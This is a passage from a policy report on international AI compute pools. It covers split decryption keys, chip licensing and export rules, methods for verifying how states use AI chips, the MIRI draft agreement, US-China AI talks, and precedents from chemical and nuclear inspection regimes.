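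A switch that sends a stop command also fails if the host cuts the connection. The pool could avoid this by using chips that need regular permission to keep working, so that a cut connection eventually stops them. If each renewal needed approval from seven of the nine members, any three could halt a run by refusing. Like the multiparty locks that Belfield described, this would need chip features that are still in research and development.

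Members' control also depends on how often the chips need renewed permission to run. With weekly renewal, a host that defied the other members could run 100,000 H100s for up to seven more days and perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than GPT-4's training run. Daily renewal would cut that to 3.5 × 10^24 but create more opportunities for technical faults. Again assuming independent faults, if each member had a 1% chance of missing a day's renewal, a system that needed all nine members to renew would stop about every twelve days, while one that needed only seven would stop about once in 34 years.

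### Splitting the key to a model

Members can keep the power to refuse decryption of a model's weights by splitting the key. The pool encrypts the weights with a single key, divides the key into shares and gives one to each member. Forethought proposes that, if technically feasible, nobody should be able to decrypt the project's weights unless two-thirds of the founders agree. With nine founders, any six could decrypt the weights, so any four could block decryption.

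In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. In a simple version, three members receive shares and any two can recover the key. Suppose the key is 7. The person setting up the system chooses a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The members receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two members can trace it back to *x* = 0 and find the 7. A member that has only the 10 learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can reach *x* = 0 at any height.

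For six of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *K* is the key, and each founder receives one of the values *f*(1) to *f*(9). Any six values determine the curve and therefore *K*. Five values fit exactly one curve for every possible key, so five founders working together know no more about *K* than an outsider. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps every possible key equally likely.

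This arrangement protects well against theft. If a spy had a 5% chance of stealing each founder's share, and the thefts were independent, the chance of stealing six would be about one in a million. The founders would be more likely to lock themselves out. If each founder had a 5% chance of losing its share, the chance that at least four would lose theirs would be 0.06%, and nobody could then decrypt the weights without a backup.

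The split key does not quite match Forethought's voting rules. The United States could veto any major decision, but 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude it. Any of those groups could decrypt the weights over its objection if they had the encrypted file. To prevent this, the pool could split the key in half, give one half to the United States, and divide the other so that any five of the eight other founders could rebuild it. Decryption would then always require the United States and at least five others.

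A larger difficulty is deciding how often the founders would have to use their shares. If the machines needed six founders' approval every time they loaded the model, four founders could stop ordinary work that the United States was entitled to order alone. If the founders approved decryption only once, the key would offer little protection afterwards.

A host could also bypass the key while the model is running, because the chips must use the decrypted weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied it from the machines' memory would no longer need the founders' permission to run it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for a frontier model.

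Hardware can make such copying harder. In confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered since the H100, a processor keeps data in a protected area and produces a signed statement about the software it is running. The founders could withhold their shares of the key until they had checked that statement. But the protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers with such access extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's versions, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A host government would have far more money and time, so for now a split key protects a stored model much better than a running one.

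Forethought's draft treaty does not provide for split keys or shut-off switches. A government that ratified it would have no legal right to either unless the negotiators added them.

### Training across national sites

Members could keep their machines in their own countries and share only the training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* presents the federated learning project of GENCI and the University of Bristol as a way for national centres to do this while keeping complete control over their data and infrastructure. The essay describes planned work and gives no results.

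The claim is convincing for the hardware. A centre can decline a round of training, stop partway through or use its chips for something else, and it never has to recover them from another country. But it can halt only its own machines. If one of ten equal sites withdrew, the other nine could still finish the run, taking about 11% longer. The site that left could not remove its past contributions from the shared model.

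Members' control over their data is also incomplete. The raw data stays at home, but the model changes that each site sends out can contain traces of it. Researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes in laboratory tests, though this becomes harder when each change combines many examples. Cryptography can hide each site's changes and show the coordinator only the sum across all sites. This would protect the data but make it harder to find a partner that had sabotaged the model.

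In the usual form of federated learning, every site receives the whole current model before each training round. Members can therefore keep using the model if the project breaks up, because each already has a copy. But this makes a split key ineffective, because four founders cannot block use of the model by refusing to decrypt weights that every site already has in readable form. Partners that wanted both local copies and an effective split key would need protected hardware at every site.

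Connection speed limits how often the sites can combine their work. Sending two terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes each way, so sites cannot exchange that much after every training step, which may last only seconds. If they worked separately for ten hours between exchanges, communication would take about 8% of the total time, but their copies of the model would diverge, which can make the combined model worse. Developers can compress what they send, but a member that accepts a worse model to keep control should know how much worse it is.

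### American control over chips abroad

Even a state that hosts, owns and operates its machines may need American permission for some uses of them. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information. In November 2026 the US government extended its export controls on shipments of such chips to also cover computing power that foreign data centres rent out.

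The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule on supplying advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to evade existing controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

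Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip capacity. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A European gigafactory with 100,000 H100-class chips would reach the threshold by renting less than 1% of its capacity to Chinese companies.

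The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre later starts providing the restricted access, its owner or operator must get authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide this access have 90 days to obtain a licence or may face restrictions on future exports. An operator that needs new hardware every few years would have good reason to comply, even though the rule does not let Washington turn off its chips.

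Linking national sites could also let one member's choice of customers affect the others' chip supply. The threshold applies to linked data centres together, including sites that share resources or balance workloads as one system, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppose ten members each rented 80 H100s to Chinese companies. Each would be far below the threshold, but together they would exceed it if the bureau treated their sites as linked. It is uncertain whether exchanging model updates would be enough to link them.

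The rule also weakens some countries' power to take their chips back. Advanced chips now need an American licence to enter Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, wherever they come from. Brazil might therefore need American permission to bring home chips it had lent to a pool's French site. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Brazil could therefore get chips more easily for a data centre run by an American company than for one run by a Brazilian company, but it would have less control over them.

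The rule removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though that control belonged to a Biden-era rule that the government never enforced. An American member could now send weights to its partners without that licence. Washington still has other ways to restrict foreign access to a model, as the June order to Anthropic showed.

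The bureau's legal authority is open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. A court might therefore narrow the rule, but a pool could not safely order billions of dollars' worth of chips on the assumption that one will.

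Most capability pools could avoid the licence requirement for remote access by turning away Chinese companies and checking who owned their other customers. This would be much harder for a restrictive pool that included China, since China would probably expect its developers to receive some of the shared compute. If they received more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, the pool's suppliers would need American licences. The United States could then obstruct the arrangement by refusing those licences, whatever voting rules the members had agreed.

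## How the pool checks what members do with their own chips

Members of a compute pool also keep chips of their own, and how much, if anything, the others need to know about their use depends on the pool's purpose. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can already verify agreements to pool resources, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. They cite the Coal and Steel Community as one precedent. Governments cannot yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, such as a ban on large training runs, but Harack and colleagues think they could after about five years of serious effort.

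A capability pool can therefore begin with existing methods. A restrictive pool also has to rule out forbidden training on chips it does not run. Its inspectors would have to count the chips factories make, locate them, determine what declared data centres are computing and search for undeclared ones.

### Counting chips at the factory

Inspectors at chip factories would receive production records, serial numbers and shipping documents, which together show how many AI chips exist and who first received them. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. The TSMC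 and memory figures come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

Investigators can already trace some shipments through customs data. No register yet tracks every chip from factory to destruction, but Ansari rates one as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no new research.

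The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose factories had made 5 million H100 equivalents, and members' registers and certificates of destruction accounted for 99% of them. Clerical errors, smuggling or a secret data centre could each explain the missing 50,000. At 40% efficiency, those chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. They would pass MAGIC's proposed limit of 10^24 operations within a day, and the limit of 10^27 in Forethought's draft treaty in about 19 months.

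The pool would also need cooperation from the places where chips are made. A pool of middle powers could ask Nvidia for sales records but could not make TSMC admit inspectors. Taiwan has not joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China is expanding its own chip industry, so a count that left out Chinese factories would become less complete every year.

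### Locating chips and sampling the register

Once a member has registered its chips, inspectors can visit its data centres, read serial numbers, and install cameras and seals to show that the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start such inspections immediately if the host let inspectors in.

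Inspectors would not have to read every serial number. If a fraction *p* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding a gap. The size of the register hardly affects this probability, but 1% of a larger register is more chips. It is 1,000 chips in a register of 100,000 and 10,000 in a register of a million, and 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing from a register of a million.

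The inspectors must choose the chips themselves and give the host no time to move hardware between sites. Each check must also be reliable. If the host could pass off a dummy as a missing chip half the time, the chance of finding a gap in 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. A gap can also result from clerical errors rather than cheating. If such errors had misplaced 0.2% of the chips, 300 checks would turn up a gap 45% of the time, so the treaty should specify how many gaps justify a full count.

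Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared sites this way, however many chips they check, because they draw their sample only from the register. If a member declared 100,000 chips and hid another 20,000, inspectors could find all 100,000 in place and still have no evidence about the other 20,000. They would need evidence from outside the register, such as factory records.

Chips could also report their own location. A server would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A member might prefer this method because it need not reveal the exact building. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret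 key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

### Establishing what declared data centres compute

At a declared data centre, the operator would give inspectors an account of its jobs and some evidence for checking it. Inspectors would have to confirm that the jobs were what the operator claimed and that they filled nearly all the machine time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. If it succeeds, it shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

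A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed how the operator used 70 million of them, the other 2 million would still allow about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which is nearly three times MAGIC's limit but only 0.3% of Forethought's. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours, even though some chips are always broken or idle. An operator could also understate how efficiently a declared job ran and use the spare capacity for something else.

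Power meters alone can show that chips are working hard, but not whether they are training AI or running a climate simulation. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though Ansari notes that researchers had not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even if no operator did so, the software would raise many false alarms. If 10 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs were forbidden and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones.

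Inspectors could learn more from network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that software can compare it with the declared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, suggests that engineers could add some versions to existing chips. It lists both the taps and the software among the problems still to solve.

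Inspectors can also re-run samples of the declared work. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on another cluster and compare the results. The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If the operator had faked 1% of the stretches, re-running 300 would expose at least one fake about 95% of the time, provided that each re-run reliably detected a fake. If a run on 100,000 chips were divided into 10,000 equal stretches, repeating 300 of those stretches, or 3% of the work, would occupy 3,000 similar chips for as long as the original run lasted.

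Both sides would have to trust this second cluster with their code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In one of the schemes Harack and colleagues propose, the two central parts are such a cluster, inspected by both sides, and purpose-built checking hardware inside each data centre. The cluster would report only whether the declared work matched the evidence, so neither side would have to read the other's code.

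Limiting the connections between chips would greatly reduce how much inspectors need to check. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, since sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run, because the chips in one exchange large model updates. They think operators could limit connections this way with minor changes to existing equipment.

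The connections would have to be very slow. Ansari reports that the participants in one training project, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it would take under three minutes at 1 gigabit a second, but about four and a half hours at 10 megabits a second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, enough to serve many users. Evaders could compress the updates to send them faster, so inspectors would have to keep revising the limit.

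### A secured processor beside each chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the check into the hardware. Each AI chip, or a small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", and everything going to or from the chip would pass through this processor. To check the size of a training run, the system would work as follows:

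1. The guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip performs for the run.
2. It signs the count with a secret key, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. The guarantee processors across the data centre combine their counts into a single claim, for example that the run used fewer than 10^24 operations.
4. Inspectors check the signatures. They learn that the claim is true, but do not see the code, the data or the exact total.

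If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the secret key. The design could also destroy the chip.

The proposal calls these guarantees flexible because members could change the rules by updating the software. The treaty could let either a chip's owner alone or a group of states change them. The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping an unlicensed large run, but it need not. Petrie and colleagues point out that a version that only verified claims would give states no new coercive power. A government that feared a foreign shut-off switch could therefore accept the signed records but refuse to let the processor enforce rules.

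Baker and colleagues class the guarantee processor with network taps, since both examine data on its way in and out of a chip. The main differences between the methods are how much they reveal and how much new hardware they need:

| Method | What inspectors could learn | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into the chip | In detail, what the chip computed | Stronger protection against owners, and perhaps new chips |
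| Guarantee processor | Signed claims about the chip's work | A sealed enclosure and a design that every member trusts |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Devices and software to analyse the traffic |
| Power sensors and re-running | Whether sampled jobs were genuine and filled the machine time | A trusted cluster, and tests that catch faked records |

The H100 already counts its own operations and can sign statements about its software. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, so the chip's owner can access them through its control software. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had built the guarantee processor or tested it against physical attack. Ansari relied on published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may have gone further.

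Ansari argues that the enclosure can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably open and alter a few chips, but could hardly alter thousands without inspectors noticing. A flaw that a manufacturer or government hid in the design would be more serious, because it would affect every chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the design and letting members take sample chips apart to compare them with it.

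Even a perfect guarantee processor could not show what people did with a result. A model that finds weaknesses in software performs much the same calculations whether its user wants to fix or exploit them. The processor would also reveal nothing about chips that did not have one.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

Inspectors looking for undeclared data centres would use satellite and infrared images, electricity records, company accounts, interviews and intelligence reports. If they found nothing, they could conclude only that there was probably no site above a certain size. The table shows how large a site would need to be to complete a forbidden run in one year at 40% efficiency. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgements about sites of roughly that size.

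| Largest training run allowed (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | How hard a site of roughly that size is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 (Forethought's draft treaty) | 79,000 | Easy |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^25 | 790 | Unclear |
| 10^24 (MAGIC and the MIRI draft) | 79 | Possibly quite difficult |

Inspectors could therefore verify a treaty limit of 10^27 mostly by looking for very large buildings, but a limit of 10^24 would require them to find an installation that might fit in a few rooms.

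These judgements apply to single sites, but a state could scatter its chips. If spreading a training run over many places reduced efficiency only slightly, 79 sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 79,000. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will become practical. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, though Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. Scher and Thiergart therefore think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

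A secret project also needs engineers, builders and suppliers. If 500 people knew about one, and each independently had a 1% chance a year of reporting it, somebody would report it in 99% of years. But a government would choose loyal people and threaten anyone who talked, and if that cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure would fall to 39%. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes without new technology, but Baker and colleagues regard their effectiveness as unclear because a government could take these precautions.

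### How soon the missing tools could exist

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that the ones a treaty needs most, such as reliable counters on chips, are the least mature. He expects the most important to take six to eight years or more. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they also assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

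Much of the difference between the timelines depends on whether existing chips can be adapted. Ansari and the MIRI draft both take their development times from a 2024 report on secure chips. Ansari then adds four years for new chips to replace enough of the old ones. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where those chips were. An early register of chips could therefore shorten the wait for better tools.

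The optimistic studies are not fully independent. Three people worked on both the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues and one of the other studies: Aaron Scher (the MIRI draft), Onni Aarne (the guarantee-processor proposal) and Miles Brundage (the RAND paper). The studies' agreement that verification can work is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be. Delay could also make verification harder, because requiring new hardware depends on chipmaking being concentrated, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036.

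### MIRI's draft agreement

The main alternative to pooling is MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, under which states and companies would keep their chips but place them under international monitoring. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks) because they believe building it with current methods could lead to human extinction.

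The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because many existing models exceed the limit, a separate rule would cap further training of a model at 10^23 operations.

Within 120 days, every cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could keep their locations and owners, but smaller owners might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely.

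Scher and colleagues believe that the MIRI draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today. The difference is partly about access, because the draft makes up for missing technology with continuous physical inspection. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Sensitive government sites could have less physical inspection and more automatic monitoring, but the draft leaves the details for later.

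The draft is weakest on small clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, assuming 50% efficiency and a faster number format than the one used in the calculations above. A hundred such groups, costing about $50 million, could in principle do it in a week if their owner linked them efficiently. The draft forbids such links, but inspectors would first have to find the groups, which are far smaller than the 100-chip sites that Scher and colleagues think may be hard to locate.

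Better algorithms would make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They therefore also propose restricting research into better training methods, which would extend monitoring from machines to the work of thousands of scientists.

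Unlike a pool, the agreement would not require governments to finance a shared machine or agree on a joint model. But it would give no new capacity to states without chips, and owners would need permission to move their own hardware. The executive council would begin with only the United States and China, each with a veto, so a European member would have no vote on the rules for its data centres unless both agreed to admit it to the council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

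### How much checking each kind of pool needs

In a capability pool, members mainly need to know whether each of them has delivered what it promised. If a member pledged 20,000 chips, inspectors can count them, run a test job to measure their speed and compare the operator's logs with the hours that users received. Members do not need to know what the others do with the rest of their machines. If 2,000 of the pledged chips were missing, the pool would lose the work those chips would have done and could ask for compensation.

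A restrictive pool needs all four steps for every member and, as far as possible, for states outside it. A shortfall of 2,000 chips would matter much more, because the missing chips might be training a forbidden model. At 40% efficiency, they could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks, but would need about 40 years for 10^27.

Some capability pools would fall between these cases, giving members copies of a joint model but forbidding certain uses, such as further training for weapons. Such a pool has to check what each member does with its copy at home. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that it runs only on approved chips with guarantee processors. Until such chips exist, a pool that needs to enforce these limits would do better to run the model centrally.

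A restrictive pool could start with a high limit, such as 10^27 operations, and focus on large sites that governments can already find. That limit would soon be too high. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take only 10^24 in a little over six years. Ansari estimates that the tools for checking such small runs might be ready around then, but only if governments began developing them now.

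### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, whose participation matters most to a restrictive pool, have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but not to inspect each other's chips. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

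In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. As of 17 November, the talks were still due that month, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

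Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship allowed.

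The channel could still help a later inspection agreement. Officials on both sides would get used to exchanging technical information, and the MIRI draft's step-by-step plan begins with transparency and confidence-building. But an incident notice contains only what the sending government knows and chooses to disclose, and a government hiding a training run would have no reason to report it.

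## Whether national control survives inspection

A state that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors remains sovereign in law. The leading authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it. In March 1921 Germany, citing its neutrality in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, refused passage to the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany argued that it could not have signed away in advance its right as a neutral to turn back arms shipments, because that right was an essential part of its sovereignty.

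The Court disagreed, with three of its twelve judges dissenting. It reasoned that a treaty may restrict how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that the state does not abandon its sovereignty by signing, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, a later legal article, describes this reasoning as a way around the apparent conflict between sovereignty and international rules.

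The Court added that judges should read an unclear limit on sovereignty narrowly, but never against its plain words. A pool treaty that promised inspectors access to every data centre would therefore cover military ones unless the text exempted them. A member could not escape the promise by passing a secrecy law afterwards, just as Germany could not rely on its neutrality orders.

The ruling came too late to help the ship, which waited at the canal for 11 days and lost two more on a detour through the Danish straits. The Court ordered Germany to pay about 140,000 francs in August 1923, nearly two and a half years after the refusal. The ship had a legal right of passage, but the canal director could still keep it out because he controlled the canal. If a host state kept a training run going on 100,000 H100s for 11 days after its partners had lawfully ordered a stop, the machines would perform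 about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as many as the GPT-4 run. Compensation two years later would not undo the training. A member's control in practice therefore depends on what each inspection measure enables other people to do to its machines.

### Four measures against the four powers

Suppose a member keeps 20,000 chips at home, outside the pool's joint projects, and the pool wants to apply four kinds of measure to them. The table shows how each measure would affect the member's four powers over those chips.

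| Measure | Use | Refuse | Halt | Take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, though moves may need notice |
| On-site inspection | Kept, but secret work is harder to hide | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Workload monitoring | Kept for work that others may know about | Kept | Kept | Kept, but unplugging the monitor looks like cheating |
| Remote disablement | Lasts only as long as the licence | Shared with whoever issues licences | Shared with whoever issues licences | The member may recover chips that do not work |

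A registry shows what a member owns and where it is. The main drawbacks for the member are less secrecy and less flexibility. Under a rule like the 14 days' notice in the MIRI draft, a member would have to wait two weeks to bring chips home from a partner's site.

Inspection and monitoring also leave the member in control of whether its chips run, but some uses depend on secrecy. An intelligence service may decide not to run a job if foreign officials would learn about it, in which case the member loses one of the reasons it wanted the chips.

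A treaty can also, in effect, let inspectors halt work that they have no technical means of stopping. The MIRI draft does this by requiring operators to switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot explain.

Remote disablement gives someone else such a means. It is most reliable when chips need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The member's 20,000 chips would then do the work of 200, perhaps enough for a few essential services.

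### Where observing becomes deciding

The same hardware can be used to monitor an AI chip or to control it. The guarantee processor beside each chip could certify that a training run stayed below 10^24 operations or, with different software, stop the run at that limit. Petrie and colleagues expect that most claims a device can check by itself could also become rules it enforces.

A member that agreed only to reporting would therefore need to know who could change the software. The pool could require an update every three months, say, to keep security fixes and rules current, and have the chips stop working without it. Whoever wrote the updates could then turn a reporting device into an enforcing one without the member's consent.

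In principle, permanent software could block certain updates, such as any that made a chip report its location. Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably could not do this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language, and write the permanent layer without errors, because nobody could correct it later. The people who control the rules might also refuse to limit themselves. To protect owners, the researchers favour devices that only verify claims, with no forced updates. But a member could then leave known security flaws in place, and its partners would have to persuade it to fix them.

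A member could still make a binding commitment by locking its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, during which it cannot undo the lock. Other states can check that the lock exists. The member loses some freedom to use its chips for, say, a year, but it chose the rule and can decline to renew it.

If chips need licences, the number of signatures each licence requires determines how many states must refuse in order to block a use. If *n* states can sign and a chip needs *m* signatures, a member that always signs for itself needs *m* − 1 of the others, so *n* − *m* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With nine states, that is three others if seven must sign and five if five must sign. If one signature is enough, a member can license itself, which protects its control but makes the licensing rule useless against a government that wants to break it.

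The length of a licence determines how much warning the member gets. A member with a new three-month licence could keep working for three months after its partners turned against it, and use that time to negotiate or find other hardware. But a pool worried about forbidden training would want much shorter licences.

A location check could also work as a licence. If a chip needs a reply from a trusted server before it will run, the server's owner can disable the chip by not replying. Members could reduce this danger by accepting replies from servers in several states. They could also agree on a minimum that no one may switch off, such as small groups of chips or approved medical software. Petrie and colleagues compare this minimum to a bill of rights, but warn that it would be hard to correct if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous.

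Ansari argues that remote disablement, location locks and enforcement built into chips would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, and that states importing chips would resist. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), often cited as a model for AI inspection, cannot remotely switch off a member's reactor. Several proposals would divide the authority to disable chips among states, but Ansari found no detailed design for doing this.

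Even with equal voting rights over licences, importers would be in a weaker position than states that can make their own chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chipmaking state could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the extra processor. An importer could not, and it would also have to trust that the manufacturer had kept no secret key.

### Managed access at chemical and nuclear sites

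Weapons inspectors have long had to work at sites with legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member can request a challenge inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. Only specially designated inspectors may conduct one, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means. For example, a state that covers a machine might let inspectors test the air around it for a banned chemical. The treaty's annex on confidential information is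 as binding as the rest of the treaty, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Guidance from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a briefing of up to three hours on access restrictions, confidentiality rules and other matters before inspectors enter a plant.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, has a similar arrangement. A state may shield commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons, but it may not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear material.

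These rules show that governments will agree to intrusive inspection if they can protect their secrets. The evidence that they will accept it in practice is weaker. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work in a real confrontation. Iran twice applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and then stopped, in 2006 and 2021.

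### Espionage through the Iraq inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's prohibited weapons. Governments lent it most of its experts and much of its equipment. UNSCOM also put cameras in Iraqi factories and laboratories, eventually at more than 300 sites, and recorded electricity use at some sites. At first, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

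American technicians built UNSCOM's relay stations. According to Gellman (1999) in The Washington Post, they were intelligence operatives who, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. The messages mostly concerned ordinary army business rather than prohibited weapons. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but they thought discovery was unlikely and the information was worth the risk. They also wanted a source that did not depend on an international body whose work might end.

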